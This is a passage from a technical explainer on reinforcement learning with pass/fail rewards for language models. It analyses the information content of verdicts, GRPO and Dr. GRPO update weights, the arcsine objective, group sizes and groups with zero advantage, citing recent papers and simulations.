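| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

A mark can't reveal more about the right answer than the answer itself does, because anyone who sees the answer can use it to mark the guess. The figure for marking is higher in the last row because it also counts the randomness in the model's choice of guess.

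On a graph with a linear axis for the pass rate, the two curves look comparable, because pass rates below 10% take up only a tenth of the width. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%, those pass rates take up four-fifths of the width, and across nearly all of that range a mark carries far less information than the answer. The logarithmic axis is the better choice if each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. That assumption comes from the scaling laws of pretraining and may not hold for reinforcement learning. The graph still shows why developers pretrain a model first, since a model that picks tokens at random would almost never produce an answer that passes.

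Longer answers widen the gap in information per token between pretraining and pass/fail training, because a whole rollout still gets only one pass/fail result. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of the run. A reasoning problem that takes more than 10,000 tokens provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. A task that takes a million tokens provides at most one bit per million tokens.

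Ord checks the figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. At roughly 30 bits of storage per parameter, he gets 3 bits per token. But a parameter's storage size is not the amount of information it learns. With the estimate of 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines cite, GPT-4 could retain only 0.2 bits per token. That is still 2,000 times what reinforcement learning could supply per token at one bit per 10,000-token rollout.

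Ord acknowledges that these totals don't show how much a model learns. The limit for reinforcement learning is a maximum, and a model may absorb only part of what either method offers. He also grants that bits differ in value, since ordinary text includes details as minor as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

Morris and colleagues make a similar argument about worked solutions. A solution contains both useful steps and incidental wording, and supervised training gives the model no way to tell them apart. In reinforcement learning, updates to features of a rollout that affect the reward keep going in the same direction, while updates to irrelevant features tend to cancel over many rollouts. This may explain why training 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K with supervised training but 91% with GRPO. However, the supervised model was also imitating text it had not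 written, and Morris and colleagues note that the results might change if it trained on its own outputs.

When a model trains on its own successful rollouts, the only new information about what passes is which rollouts succeeded, because the model wrote the tokens before the verifier marked them. Imitating fresh rollouts that passed is the same update as REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0. The number of tokens in the training loss therefore doesn't determine how much the model can learn about the reward.

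### Billions of coordinates from one number

The one-bit limit is consistent with a gradient that has a separate value for each of the model's billions of parameters, because those values come from the rollout rather than the verdict.

Kulkarni and colleagues also trained TinyLoRA adapters without gradients, which provides a practical test. Their method sets the adapter's few parameters, counts how many of 256 problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of all the results so far to choose the next settings. The count holds at most about 8 bits, while the separate verdicts could hold up to 256 bits. With four parameters or fewer, this search matched or beat GRPO on average. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with four parameters, it gained 10.3 points on MATH-500, compared with 6.9 for GRPO.

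The advantage disappeared with more parameters. With 256, GRPO led by an average of 4.7 points across two Qwen models. A search that uses only counts has to try different settings to find out how each parameter affects the model, and the number of possible settings grows quickly as parameters are added. The gradient is very useful for training because it shows directly how to make a given rollout more or less likely, even though it adds no information about which rollouts pass.

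### Small messages and large changes

The one-bit limit applies to information about the reward, not to how much a model's behaviour can change. In a 13-parameter adapter, changing one coefficient alters millions of weights across many matrices. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already know enough to solve the problems and need only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Behaviour can change even when the reward has no information about correctness, as it did with Mao and colleagues' random rewards.

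Reinforcement learning can improve a pretrained model within a few steps, perhaps because it only has to make the model more likely to use methods it already knows. Ten steps of the DeepSeek-R1 run provided 5,120 pass/fail verdicts, and so at most 5,120 bits. That would be far too little to teach a model English or algebra, but it may be plenty for this smaller change. The explanation is speculative because nobody has measured how many bits such a change requires, but it fits the TinyLoRA experiments, where the same tiny adapters helped Qwen much more than Llama.

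The limit restricts how many alternatives the verdicts can distinguish. With n bits, a trainer can select one of at most 2ⁿ possible outcomes. Suppose a model has to memorise a thousand random ten-digit telephone numbers. Each number has 33.2 bits of information, so the full list has about 33,000. Pretraining can't help the model guess them, so each guess has a one-in-ten-billion chance of being right. Supervised training provides all 33.2 bits each time it shows the model a number, while reinforcement learning would need billions of rollouts to find even the first.

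Ord suspects that this shortage of information will make reinforcement learning narrow. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, so improvements can appear in unexpected places. Reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks developers choose, but he expects fewer gains elsewhere. He presents this as a hypothesis, and his main evidence comes from older game-playing systems, including a program that was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses.

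## Why the gradient signal is strongest near a 50% pass rate

Prompts A, B and C, which the model passes 2%, 50% and 90% of the time, produce updates of different sizes, and their verdicts carry different amounts of information. The size of an update depends on how fast the pass rate changes as training adjusts the model's parameters, and pass rates near 0% and 100% usually change more slowly.

### Pass rates and log-odds

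The log-odds of passing, ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)), put the pass rate on a scale with no upper or lower limit. With natural logarithms, the log-odds are −3.9 for prompt A, 0 for B and 2.2 for C. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises B from 50% to 73%, but raises A only from 2% to 5.3% and C from 90% to 96%.

Calculus gives the general rule. Since ℓ = log p − log(1 − p), its derivative with respect to p is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which equals 1/(p(1 − p)). The chain rule then gives

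∇p = p(1 − p) ∇ℓ.

The factor p(1 − p) is also the variance of a pass/fail reward. It is 0.0196 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.09 for C. If the log-odds of all three prompts were equally easy to move, B's gradient would be about 13 times as long as A's and 2.8 times as long as C's.

A 50% pass rate gives the longest gradient only if ∇ℓ has about the same length on every prompt, which is an assumption about the model. If A's log-odds were 13 times as easy to move as B's, the two pass rates would respond equally fast.

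The assumption roughly holds in one simple case, where the answer is a single token and training directly adjusts the logits, the numbers from which a model computes its token probabilities. The length of ∇ℓ then lies between 1 and √2, whatever the pass rate.

The gradient can peak at a pass rate other than 50%. Suppose a solution uses the same skill ten times, each use succeeds independently with probability q, and training adjusts the log-odds of q. The pass rate is then q¹⁰, and its gradient is largest at a pass rate of 39%. The peak is below 50% because ∇ℓ, the gradient of the pass rate's log-odds, is larger at low pass rates. It is about 2.5 times as large at a 2% pass rate as at 50%, because a weaker skill leaves more room for improvement at each of the ten steps.

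The log-odds gradient also has a direct meaning in terms of rollouts. Let m₊ be the average score of passing rollouts and m₋ the average score of failing ones. The policy gradient formula gives ∇p = p m₊, so ∇log p = m₊. The same argument for failures gives ∇log(1 − p) = m₋. Subtracting one from the other,

∇ℓ = m₊ − m₋.

The log-odds are therefore easy to change when the parameter updates that make passing rollouts more likely differ greatly from those that make failing rollouts more likely.

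### Two arguments from reward variance

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, call p(1 − p) the learnability of a prompt and use it to limit how much one update can improve the model. For a small enough step along the gradient, the pass rate rises by about the step size times the squared length of ∇p. Their theorem limits that squared length:

‖∇p‖² ≤ E‖S‖² × p(1 − p),

where S is a rollout's score. They assume that the reward arrives only at the end of the rollout. They also assume that, for any two tokens in a rollout, the product of their scores is uncorrelated with the product of their advantages. The inequality above doesn't need that second assumption, since it follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to ∇p = E[(R − p)S]. The assumption matters for algorithms such as PPO, where the advantage differs from token to token.

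The inequality sets an upper limit on improvement but doesn't guarantee any. The ratio of its two sides equals the share of the score's variance that comes from the difference between passing and failing rollouts. In a rollout of several thousand tokens, most of the score's variance may come from wording choices that don't affect the verdict, which would leave the gradient far below the limit.

A limit can also peak at a pass rate where the gradient is not largest. For REINFORCE without a baseline, the same theorem has p in place of p(1 − p), so the limit is highest at a 100% pass rate. Yet a baseline does not change the gradient, ∇p. The log-odds formula gives the gradient's squared length exactly, as p²(1 − p)²‖∇ℓ‖². If ∇ℓ has the same length on both prompts, one small step on B raises B's pass rate 163 times as much as an equivalent step on A raises A's.

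*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on how far training would eventually move the model from its initial policy. The training objective rewards passes and penalises the model, with strength β, for moving away from its initial version. The best policy under this objective multiplies the initial probability of every passing rollout by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The paper measures the distance from the initial policy to the best one by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the initial policy's pass rate on the prompt, and the bound is highest at p = 0.5.

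Their proof assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1 and drops the higher-order terms. The exact divergence, which follows from their own formulas, is

log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β.

At p = 0.5, the divergence is always less than the stated lower bound. The gap is small when β is large but grows as β falls. With β = 1 the divergence is 0.120 and the bound is 0.125, while with β = 0.1 they are 4.3 and 12.5. The expression is therefore an approximation for large β, not a lower bound.

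With a weak penalty, the approximation fails and the peak moves away from 50%. At β = 0.1, the exact divergence is highest at a pass rate of about 10%, where it is 6.7, compared with 4.3 at 50%. The best policy then passes almost every time, so the model must change more to reach it on a hard prompt. The divergence also measures how much the policy would eventually change, not how much it learns in one step. Bae and colleagues' training experiments, which favoured intermediate pass rates, are better evidence for their method than this derivation is.

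### The update from one group

Training works from a finite group of rollouts, so the next step is to find the update that a group with k passes produces. Suppose the group is mixed, meaning that it has at least one pass and at least one failure. Let s̄₊ be the mean score of its passing rollouts and s̄₋ the mean score of its failing ones. Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update from the group is

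g = σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the same number that GRPO divides by. The proof takes three steps.

1. *Write out the advantages.* The mean reward is k/G. Subtracting it and dividing by σ gives each pass an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ) and each failure an advantage of −k/(Gσ).

2. *Add up the weighted scores.* The scores of the k passes sum to k s̄₊, and the scores of the G − k failures sum to (G − k) s̄₋. Multiplying each sum by its advantage and averaging over the group gives g = [k(G − k)/(G²σ)] (s̄₊ − s̄₋).

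3. *Simplify.* Since k(G − k)/G² = σ², the factor in front is σ²/σ = σ.

In the worked group, with two passes out of eight, σ is 0.433. The advantages of the passes add up to 3.46, and dividing that by 8 also gives 0.433.

The result holds for any model and any group size, as long as the rollouts come from the current model and the clipping rule and KL penalty have no effect. Thrampoulidis and colleagues had already used the same expression, which they credit to earlier work. Bay and Yearick's main contribution is to work out what the expression implies for groups of a fixed size.

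The formula may look odd, because GRPO divides by σ and still ends up with an update proportional to σ. Without the division, the update would be proportional to σ². Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant whose name stands for "GRPO Done Right", leaves the division out and so has the update

g = σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋).

For groups of eight, the two rules give these weights to the difference between the mean scores:

| Passes out of 8 | GRPO weight (σ) | Dr. GRPO weight (σ²) |
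|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A group with one pass gets 66% of the weight of an even split under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, find the same peak by adding up the positive advantages in a group. For a group of G rollouts, the total reaches its maximum of G/2 when half of them pass. In a group of eight, it rises from 2.65 with one pass to 4 with four. To connect this total to the length of the gradient, they assume that gradients are nearly the same among the passing rollouts and among the failing ones. This assumption is unnecessary for pass/fail rewards, because the identity holds for the average gradients of the passing and failing rollouts, however much individual rollouts differ.

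On average, s̄₊ − s̄₋ equals m₊ − m₋, which is the log-odds gradient ∇ℓ. In very large groups, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)). The average GRPO update is then √(p(1 − p)) ∇ℓ, and the average Dr. GRPO update is p(1 − p) ∇ℓ, which equals ∇p.

### The arcsine objective

Dr. GRPO's objective is therefore the average pass rate over all prompts. With large groups, GRPO's update is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe GRPO as maximising the average of this function instead of the average pass rate.

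Statisticians have long used the arcsine function to put proportions on a scale where sampling error is about the same everywhere. If we estimate a pass rate p from G rollouts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/G), which is largest at 50%. After the arcsine transformation, it is about 1/√G at any pass rate. The transformation stretches both ends of the scale, so the distance from 1% to 2% is about four times the distance from 50% to 51%.

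GRPO weights a small gain in pass rate by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 4.6 at 5% or 95%, and 7.1 for prompt A. Critics of the division call this GRPO's difficulty bias. The update is still largest at 50%, because a percentage point is harder to gain at the extremes, and this effect is stronger than the extra weight. The peak is flatter than Dr. GRPO's.

Bay and Yearick calculated how GRPO and Dr. GRPO would divide their updates across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. The pass rates come from 64 rollouts of Llama-3.1-8B on each problem. With very large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total weight under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. Problems with pass rates between 40% and 60% would receive 17.5% under GRPO and 22.8% under Dr. GRPO. The calculation assumes that ∇ℓ has the same length on every problem.

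Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, also derive the arcsine function, and they show that other training rules correspond to other functions of the pass rate. Each function implies a different weight on the log-odds gradient, and so a different pass rate at which the average update is largest:

| Rule | Function it maximises | Weight on ∇ℓ | Pass rate with the largest weight |
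|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | p | p(1 − p) | 50% |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | √(p(1 − p)) | 50% |
| Dividing by the variance instead | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1 | none |
| GRPO multiplied by 1 − p | arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)) | (1 − p)√(p(1 − p)) | 25% |
| Imitating only the passes | log p | 1 − p | towards 0% |

The table assumes large groups. Dividing by the variance cancels the pass rate, so the average update is no larger for a 50% prompt than for any other. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive the fourth rule, which some developers use to emphasise hard prompts. In the last rule, the model samples until it has passing rollouts and then averages their scores. If it instead stops after eight attempts and skips the prompt when none pass, the average update is largest at a pass rate of about 24%.

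Thrampoulidis and colleagues also show how to derive advantages from a chosen objective. A developer picks any smooth function F of the pass rate and multiplies the usual GRPO advantages by F′(k/G) × σ. Choosing F(p) = p gives a factor of σ, which turns GRPO back into Dr. GRPO.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate. With only one prompt, they all reach their maximum at the same pass rate, because they all increase with it. A model that could solve every prompt would maximise all of them. The choice of function affects which prompts improve first, and also the final model when improving on one prompt makes another worse. Davis and Recht compare it to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

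### Signal and noise

A simple calculation seems to contradict the claim that an even split is best. In any mixed group, each pass has a squared GRPO advantage of (G − k)/k and each failure has one of k/(G − k). Adding them up gives

k × (G − k)/k + (G − k) × k/(G − k) = G.

With one pass in a group of eight, the pass has a squared advantage of 7 and the seven failures have 1/7 each, for a total of 8. With four passes, all eight squared advantages are 1, so the total is again 8. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) proves the same result with a total of G − 1, because it uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. The paper uses this result to argue that a prompt's difficulty matters through how often it produces a mixed group. But according to the identity, an even split has 1.5 times the weight of a group with one pass.

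The two results measure different parts of the update. Each rollout's score can be written as the average for its verdict plus a deviation: m₊ + eᵢ for a pass and m₋ + eᵢ for a failure. Suppose that the deviations are independent and that all of them have the same expected squared length v. The GRPO update is then

g = σ(m₊ − m₋) + (1/G)(A₁e₁ + … + A_G e_G).

The first term is the signal, which would be the same for any group with k passes. The second is noise, which depends on which rollouts the model happened to write. Since the deviations are independent, their products with one another average to zero, and the noise has an expected squared length of

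(v/G²) × (A₁² + … + A_G²) = v/G.

The noise does not depend on k because the squared advantages always sum to G. The signal does depend on k, through σ. A more even split therefore improves the ratio of signal to noise:

| Passes out of 8 | Signal, as a share of the even split's | Noise, as a share of the even split's | Groups needed to match one even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 66% | 100% | 2.3 |
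| 2 or 6 | 87% | 100% | 1.3 |
| 3 or 5 | 97% | 100% | 1.07 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The last column shows how many independent groups with the same log-odds gradient would be needed for an equally reliable average.

Similarly, in a medical trial with eight patients, comparing four who took a drug with four who did not is more reliable than comparing one with seven, because a single patient's result could easily be unusual. When only one rollout in a group passes, s̄₊ is that rollout's score, including everything in it that had nothing to do with passing.

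A more even split between passes and failures may hardly change the overall length of the update. Suppose v is 100 times the squared length of ∇ℓ, so that a rollout's score is mostly noise. In a group of eight, going from one pass to four would strengthen the signal by 51% but lengthen the whole update by only about 0.6%. The length of a measured gradient can therefore be a poor measure of how much a prompt teaches.

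This explains some conflicting claims about gradient size. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and argue that the expected squared length of the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p). This holds for a single rollout's contribution if the length of its score is unrelated to the verdict, but most of that contribution may be noise. The squared length of the true gradient is proportional to p²(1 − p)² when ∇ℓ has the same length on every prompt. Foster and colleagues write that GRPO's division removes the effect of p(1 − p) on the expected size of the gradient. It removes the effect on the noise, but the signal still varies with √(p(1 − p)).

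Baroian and Berger also use the mean absolute advantage, which is a better guide to the signal. Under their rule, this mean is exactly 2σ², twice the weight that Dr. GRPO gives to the difference between the mean scores.

Leaving out the division by σ multiplies a group's signal and noise by the same σ, so the group is no more reliable on its own. But it changes how much each group counts when the trainer combines many prompts into one update. Under GRPO, every mixed group adds the same amount of noise if v is the same for all of them. Dr. GRPO reduces the contribution of lopsided groups, which have the weakest signal, so they add less noise.

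It is reasonable to assume that the deviations are independent, since the model writes each rollout separately. Equal variance is more doubtful, because there are often more ways to fail than to pass, so failing rollouts may differ more from one another. If the scores of failing rollouts had four times the variance of the scores of passing rollouts, the most reliable group would have one pass for every two failures, a pass rate of 33%.

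### Three curves with the same peak

The binary entropy H(p), the variance p(1 − p) and the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) all treat passes and failures symmetrically, and all three peak at 50%. They fall away from the peak at different rates:

| Pass rate | Entropy, as a share of its peak | Variance, as a share of its peak | Standard deviation, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 14% | 8% | 28% |
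| 5% or 95% | 29% | 19% | 44% |
| 10% or 90% | 47% | 36% | 60% |
| 25% or 75% | 81% | 75% | 87% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The entropy is the most information that one verdict can carry. The variance multiplies the log-odds gradient ∇ℓ in ∇p, and therefore in Dr. GRPO's average update. The standard deviation multiplies it in GRPO's average update when groups are large. All three rank prompts in the same order, but they fall by different amounts as the pass rate moves away from 50%. At a 10% pass rate, the variance is 36% of its peak, the entropy 47% and the standard deviation 60%. None of the three includes the length of ∇ℓ, which could change the order.

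### How many rollouts a group needs

The GRPO weight √(p(1 − p)) applies only to very large groups. In smaller groups the average weight is lower, partly because groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail produce no update. Bay and Yearick define a group's fidelity as its average weight divided by the large-group weight. With eight rollouts, fidelity is 93% at a pass rate of 50% but 54% at 5%. The same calculation gives 70% for prompt C and 36% for prompt A.

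To reach a fidelity of 1 − ε, a group needs approximately

G = 1/(8εp(1 − p))

rollouts. The exact requirements are higher, especially at extreme pass rates. This table gives the exact group size, with the result of the formula in brackets:

| Pass rate | 90% fidelity | 95% fidelity | 99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 (5) | 11 (10) | 51 (50) |
| 30% or 70% | 9 (6) | 14 (12) | 61 (60) |
| 10% or 90% | 22 (14) | 36 (28) | 144 (139) |
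| 5% or 95% | 42 (26) | 69 (53) | 273 (263) |

A prompt with a 5% pass rate needs 69 rollouts for 95% fidelity, about six times as many as a prompt with a 50% pass rate. Bay and Yearick conclude that using the same group size for every prompt gives medium prompts too many rollouts and very easy and very hard ones too few.

That conclusion goes further than the law supports. Fidelity measures how close the average GRPO update comes to its large-group value, not how noisy the update is or how much the model learns from each rollout. For Dr. GRPO, the average weight is (1 − 1/G)p(1 − p), so fidelity is 1 − 1/G at every pass rate, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates for the shortfall. GRPO needs larger groups at extreme pass rates because it divides by the standard deviation.

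Group size also affects the difficulty bias. When passes are very rare, almost every mixed group has exactly one pass, and GRPO's average weight is about p√(G − 1). This is proportional to p, as in Dr. GRPO, rather than to √p, as in very large groups. With groups of eight, GRPO gives prompt B about 9 times the weight of prompt A, compared with 3.6 times in very large groups and 13 times under Dr. GRPO. At the group sizes many developers use, GRPO therefore loses much of the arcsine objective's extra emphasis on hard prompts.

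### A simulation with 6,000 prompts

Bay and Yearick tested these formulas in a simulation without a language model. They created 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own parameter, which set the log-odds of passing. They took the starting pass rates from Big-Math. In each of 150 steps, the simulation drew eight pass/fail results for every prompt and used them to update that prompt's parameter.

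The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average pass rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. A third version, which redrew every group that was all passes or all failures, improved fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Over the run, GRPO gave 17.0% of its total update to prompts with pass rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 14.3% for Dr. GRPO. This gap is much smaller than the one Bay and Yearick calculated for very large groups. The share of groups that produced no update closely matched their formula.

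The simulation confirms the algebra, but it relies on assumptions that a real model might violate. Each prompt has one parameter, its log-odds, so ∇ℓ is always exactly 1. All passing results for a prompt share one score and all failing results share another, so v is zero, and the simulation can't show whether balanced groups give more reliable updates. No two prompts share a parameter, so practice on one can't help or harm another.

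GRPO's lead on the hardest prompts may also depend on the learning rate. GRPO's weight is σ, while Dr. GRPO's is σ². Since σ is never more than 0.5, GRPO's update is at least twice as large for every mixed group. Unless the learning rates compensate for this, GRPO will improve faster on medium prompts too. Bay and Yearick propose training a full language model and recording the size of its updates at each pass rate, which would show whether the log-odds of hard and medium prompts are equally easy to move.

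## Groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails

When a group's rewards are all equal, subtracting their mean leaves only zeros. The standard deviation is also zero, so GRPO's advantage formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting these advantages to zero. Sha and colleagues get the same result by adding 0.0001 to the standard deviation before dividing.

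### How often it happens

Each rollout passes with probability p, independently of the others. All G rollouts therefore pass with probability p^G, and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. A group can't do both, so the probability of a zero-advantage group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

Prompt A has a 2% pass rate, so all eight rollouts in a group fail with probability 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one pass and one failure, is about 15%.

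| Prompt | Pass rate | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 15% | 28% |
| B | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| C | 90% | 57% | 81% |

Larger groups are mixed more often, but each one takes more rollouts. On prompt A, the trainer generates an average of 54 rollouts to get one mixed group of 8, and 58 to get one mixed group of 16.

A dataset's average pass rate doesn't reliably predict how many groups will be mixed. Prompts A, B and C have an average pass rate of 47%. A single prompt with that pass rate would produce a zero-advantage group of eight less than 1% of the time, but these three produce one 43% of the time. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that when pass rates vary, using the average always underestimates the share of zero-advantage groups, because the curve p^G + (1 − p)^G bends upwards towards both ends.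 When they trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with groups of four, 69% of the 800 groups in one run's log had zero advantage. Every rollout failed in 55% of the groups and passed in 14.5%.

Bay and Yearick estimated the share on Big-Math from its 64 recorded rollouts per problem. They applied the formula to each problem's recorded pass rate, and for smaller groups they also drew rollouts directly from the records:

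| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-advantage groups, by formula | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |
| Zero-advantage groups, drawn from the records | 59% | 43% | 30% | – | – |

The formula's estimate that 17% of groups of 64 have equal rewards is too high. The 64 recorded rollouts for each problem form one such group, and only 11.2% of these groups had equal rewards. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. The estimate is too high because the formula uses each problem's recorded pass rate as its true pass rate. For example, if a problem has one pass in 64, the formula gives a 36% chance of 64 failures, even though the recorded group was mixed.

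Some of the 11.2% of problems recorded as "never solved" would probably yield a pass in a larger group, because a problem with a true pass rate of 1% fails 64 times in a row 53% of the time. Bay and Yearick call these problems irreducible and expect them to produce no signal at any group size, but the records don't establish that.

### Changes during training

Successful training makes zero-advantage groups more common on prompts the model already solves fairly often. If prompt C's pass rate rises from 90% to 95%, the share of its groups of eight with zero advantage rises from 43% to 66%. At a 99% pass rate, the share is 92%. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the share across all prompts climbed towards 100% as pass rates on the artificial prompts neared 100%.

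On hard prompts, the share of zero-advantage groups falls at first, because a model that begins to solve a prompt produces more mixed groups until its pass rate on that prompt passes 50%. In *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model training on MATH produced more zero-advantage groups as it improved. An 8-billion-parameter model training on a harder dataset initially solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so every answer failed in nearly all its groups, and the share of zero-advantage groups later declined. Across the two runs, these groups made up between about 30% and 99% of a batch.

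These groups shrink the effective batch. With 32 prompts per step and a zero-advantage share of 44%, only about 18 prompts contribute to the reward-driven part of the update. If the trainer still averages over all 32, the signal falls to 56% of its full strength. The noise falls only to √0.56 ≈ 75%, so it grows by a third relative to the signal. At a share of 90%, about three prompts contribute and the relative noise is 3.2 times as high as with a full batch. These figures assume that the mixed groups are equally informative. Many optimizers rescale each step according to the recent size of the gradient, which can restore the update's length but doesn't reduce its relative noise. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, discards zero-advantage groups and samples replacements to keep the batch full.

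Some recipes add a KL penalty, which still acts on a group when all its advantages are zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect with 190 MATH problems that a small Qwen model had always or never solved in 512 attempts. On these problems the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the update. A large share of such groups can therefore hold the model near its reference copy while the few mixed groups push it away. Sha and colleagues left the penalty out of their main experiments, so groups with all-zero advantages contributed nothing there.

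### How many passed, and which ones

A group with equal rewards still contains information, all of it in the number of passes. Suppose prompt B has many acceptable solutions, so that its eight verdicts are independent and carry 8 bits in total. The number of passes can be anything from 0 to 8, with 4 the most likely, and its entropy is about 2.5 bits. The other 5.5 bits concern which rollouts passed. Four passes can be arranged in 70 ways, worth 6.1 bits, and one pass in 8 ways, worth 3 bits. Zero or eight passes can be arranged in only one way, so there is nothing more to learn once the number is known.

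Subtracting the group mean makes the advantages sum to zero whether one rollout passed or seven did, so the number of passes doesn't make the group as a whole more or less likely. In a mixed group, the number still affects the weights, since a lone pass gets a larger advantage than one of four. When every rollout passes or every rollout fails, the number of passes is the only information in the rewards, and the update doesn't use it because every advantage is zero.

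The amount is usually small, because these groups come mostly from prompts with predictable results. Eight failures on prompt A carry 0.23 bits of surprise, and eight passes on prompt C carry 1.2 bits. Eight passes on prompt B would carry 8 bits, but they occur in only one of every 256 groups for that prompt.

The gradient shows the same pattern. Suppose a trainer gives every rollout in an all-fail group an advantage of −1. On average, the update is then −m₋, where m₋ is the average score of failing rollouts. Since m₋ = ∇log(1 − p) = −p∇ℓ, the average push is

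p ∇ℓ,

which does raise the log-odds of passing. Similarly, an advantage of +1 for every rollout in an all-pass group gives an average push of m₊ = (1 − p)∇ℓ.

On prompt A, the push from an all-fail group therefore has a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.331 for a GRPO group with one pass. If both groups have the same noise, as in the earlier signal-and-noise calculation, it takes about 270 all-fail groups to match one group with one pass. On prompt C, it takes about 11 all-pass groups to match one group with one failure. If a model never solves a prompt, p is zero and punishing its failures adds only noise.

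### Baselines from outside the group

Any baseline that doesn't come from the group's own rewards gives these groups a nonzero advantage. PPO's value model provides one. If it correctly predicts a 2% pass rate for prompt A, each failure in an all-fail group gets an advantage of −0.02. If it predicts 90% for C, each pass in an all-pass group gets +0.1. These advantages are small because the results were close to the predictions. However, PPO has to train the value model as a second network, which GRPO was designed to avoid, and a poorly trained one will predict the wrong pass rates. SPO, a 2025 method that Nie and colleagues describe, instead keeps a running estimate of the expected reward across steps.

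A trainer can also use the mean reward of the whole batch as the baseline. In a batch with equal numbers of A, B and C, that baseline is 0.47, so a failure on A gets an advantage of −0.47 and a pass on C gets +0.53. The average gradient for each prompt is still almost exactly ∇p, because the baseline barely depends on any single rollout. But the gradient is noisier, because most of each advantage now reflects the prompt's difficulty. The average squared advantage is about 11 times as large on A and 3 times as large on C as it would be if the baseline were the prompt's own pass rate.

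Nie and colleagues tested the simplest choice, a fixed reference. Their Sign rule gives every pass an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. They prove that, on average, the push from all-fail groups raises the probability that at least one of G rollouts passes. To show this, they multiply the average push, p∇ℓ, by the probability of an all-fail group, (1 − p)^G. The product, (1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p, is 1/G times the gradient of 1 − (1 − p)^G, the probability of at least one pass.

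They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps and compared Sign with a rule that they call Dr. GRPO, although it divides by the standard deviation as GRPO does:

| Rule | Group size | Runs | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 25.5% | – |
| Group mean, divided by the standard deviation | 4 | 7 | 28.4% | 26.5–30.6% |
| Sign | 4 | 7 | 73.8% | 64.6–90.1% |
| Group mean, divided by the standard deviation | 8 | 7 | 81.7% | 80.9–82.2% |
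| Sign | 8 | 5 | 85.8% | 82.6–93.6% |

The gap at group size 4 is very large, and the average gradient can't easily explain it. Sign amounts to doubling the reward and subtracting a constant, so its average update over all groups is exactly 2∇p. Nie and colleagues calculate that the other rule's average update is about 1.4∇p at a pass rate of 25% and a group size of 4. The two average updates point in the same direction on that prompt, and Sign's is only about 40% larger. Nie and colleagues conclude that the share of groups with any signal matters more than the average size of the update.

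Another possible explanation is a simple fault in almost every failing rollout, such as not finishing or not stating the answer in the expected form. The starting accuracy of 25.5% is suspiciously low, given that the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began at 76% on the same benchmark in the TinyLoRA experiments. Punishing every failure could correct a shared fault quickly, even without a passing rollout for comparison. All the rules also used the same learning rate, which may have suited Sign better. Sign's advantage shrank to 4.1 points at group size 8, although every Sign run still finished ahead of every run with the other rule.

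### Weighting tokens by their entropy

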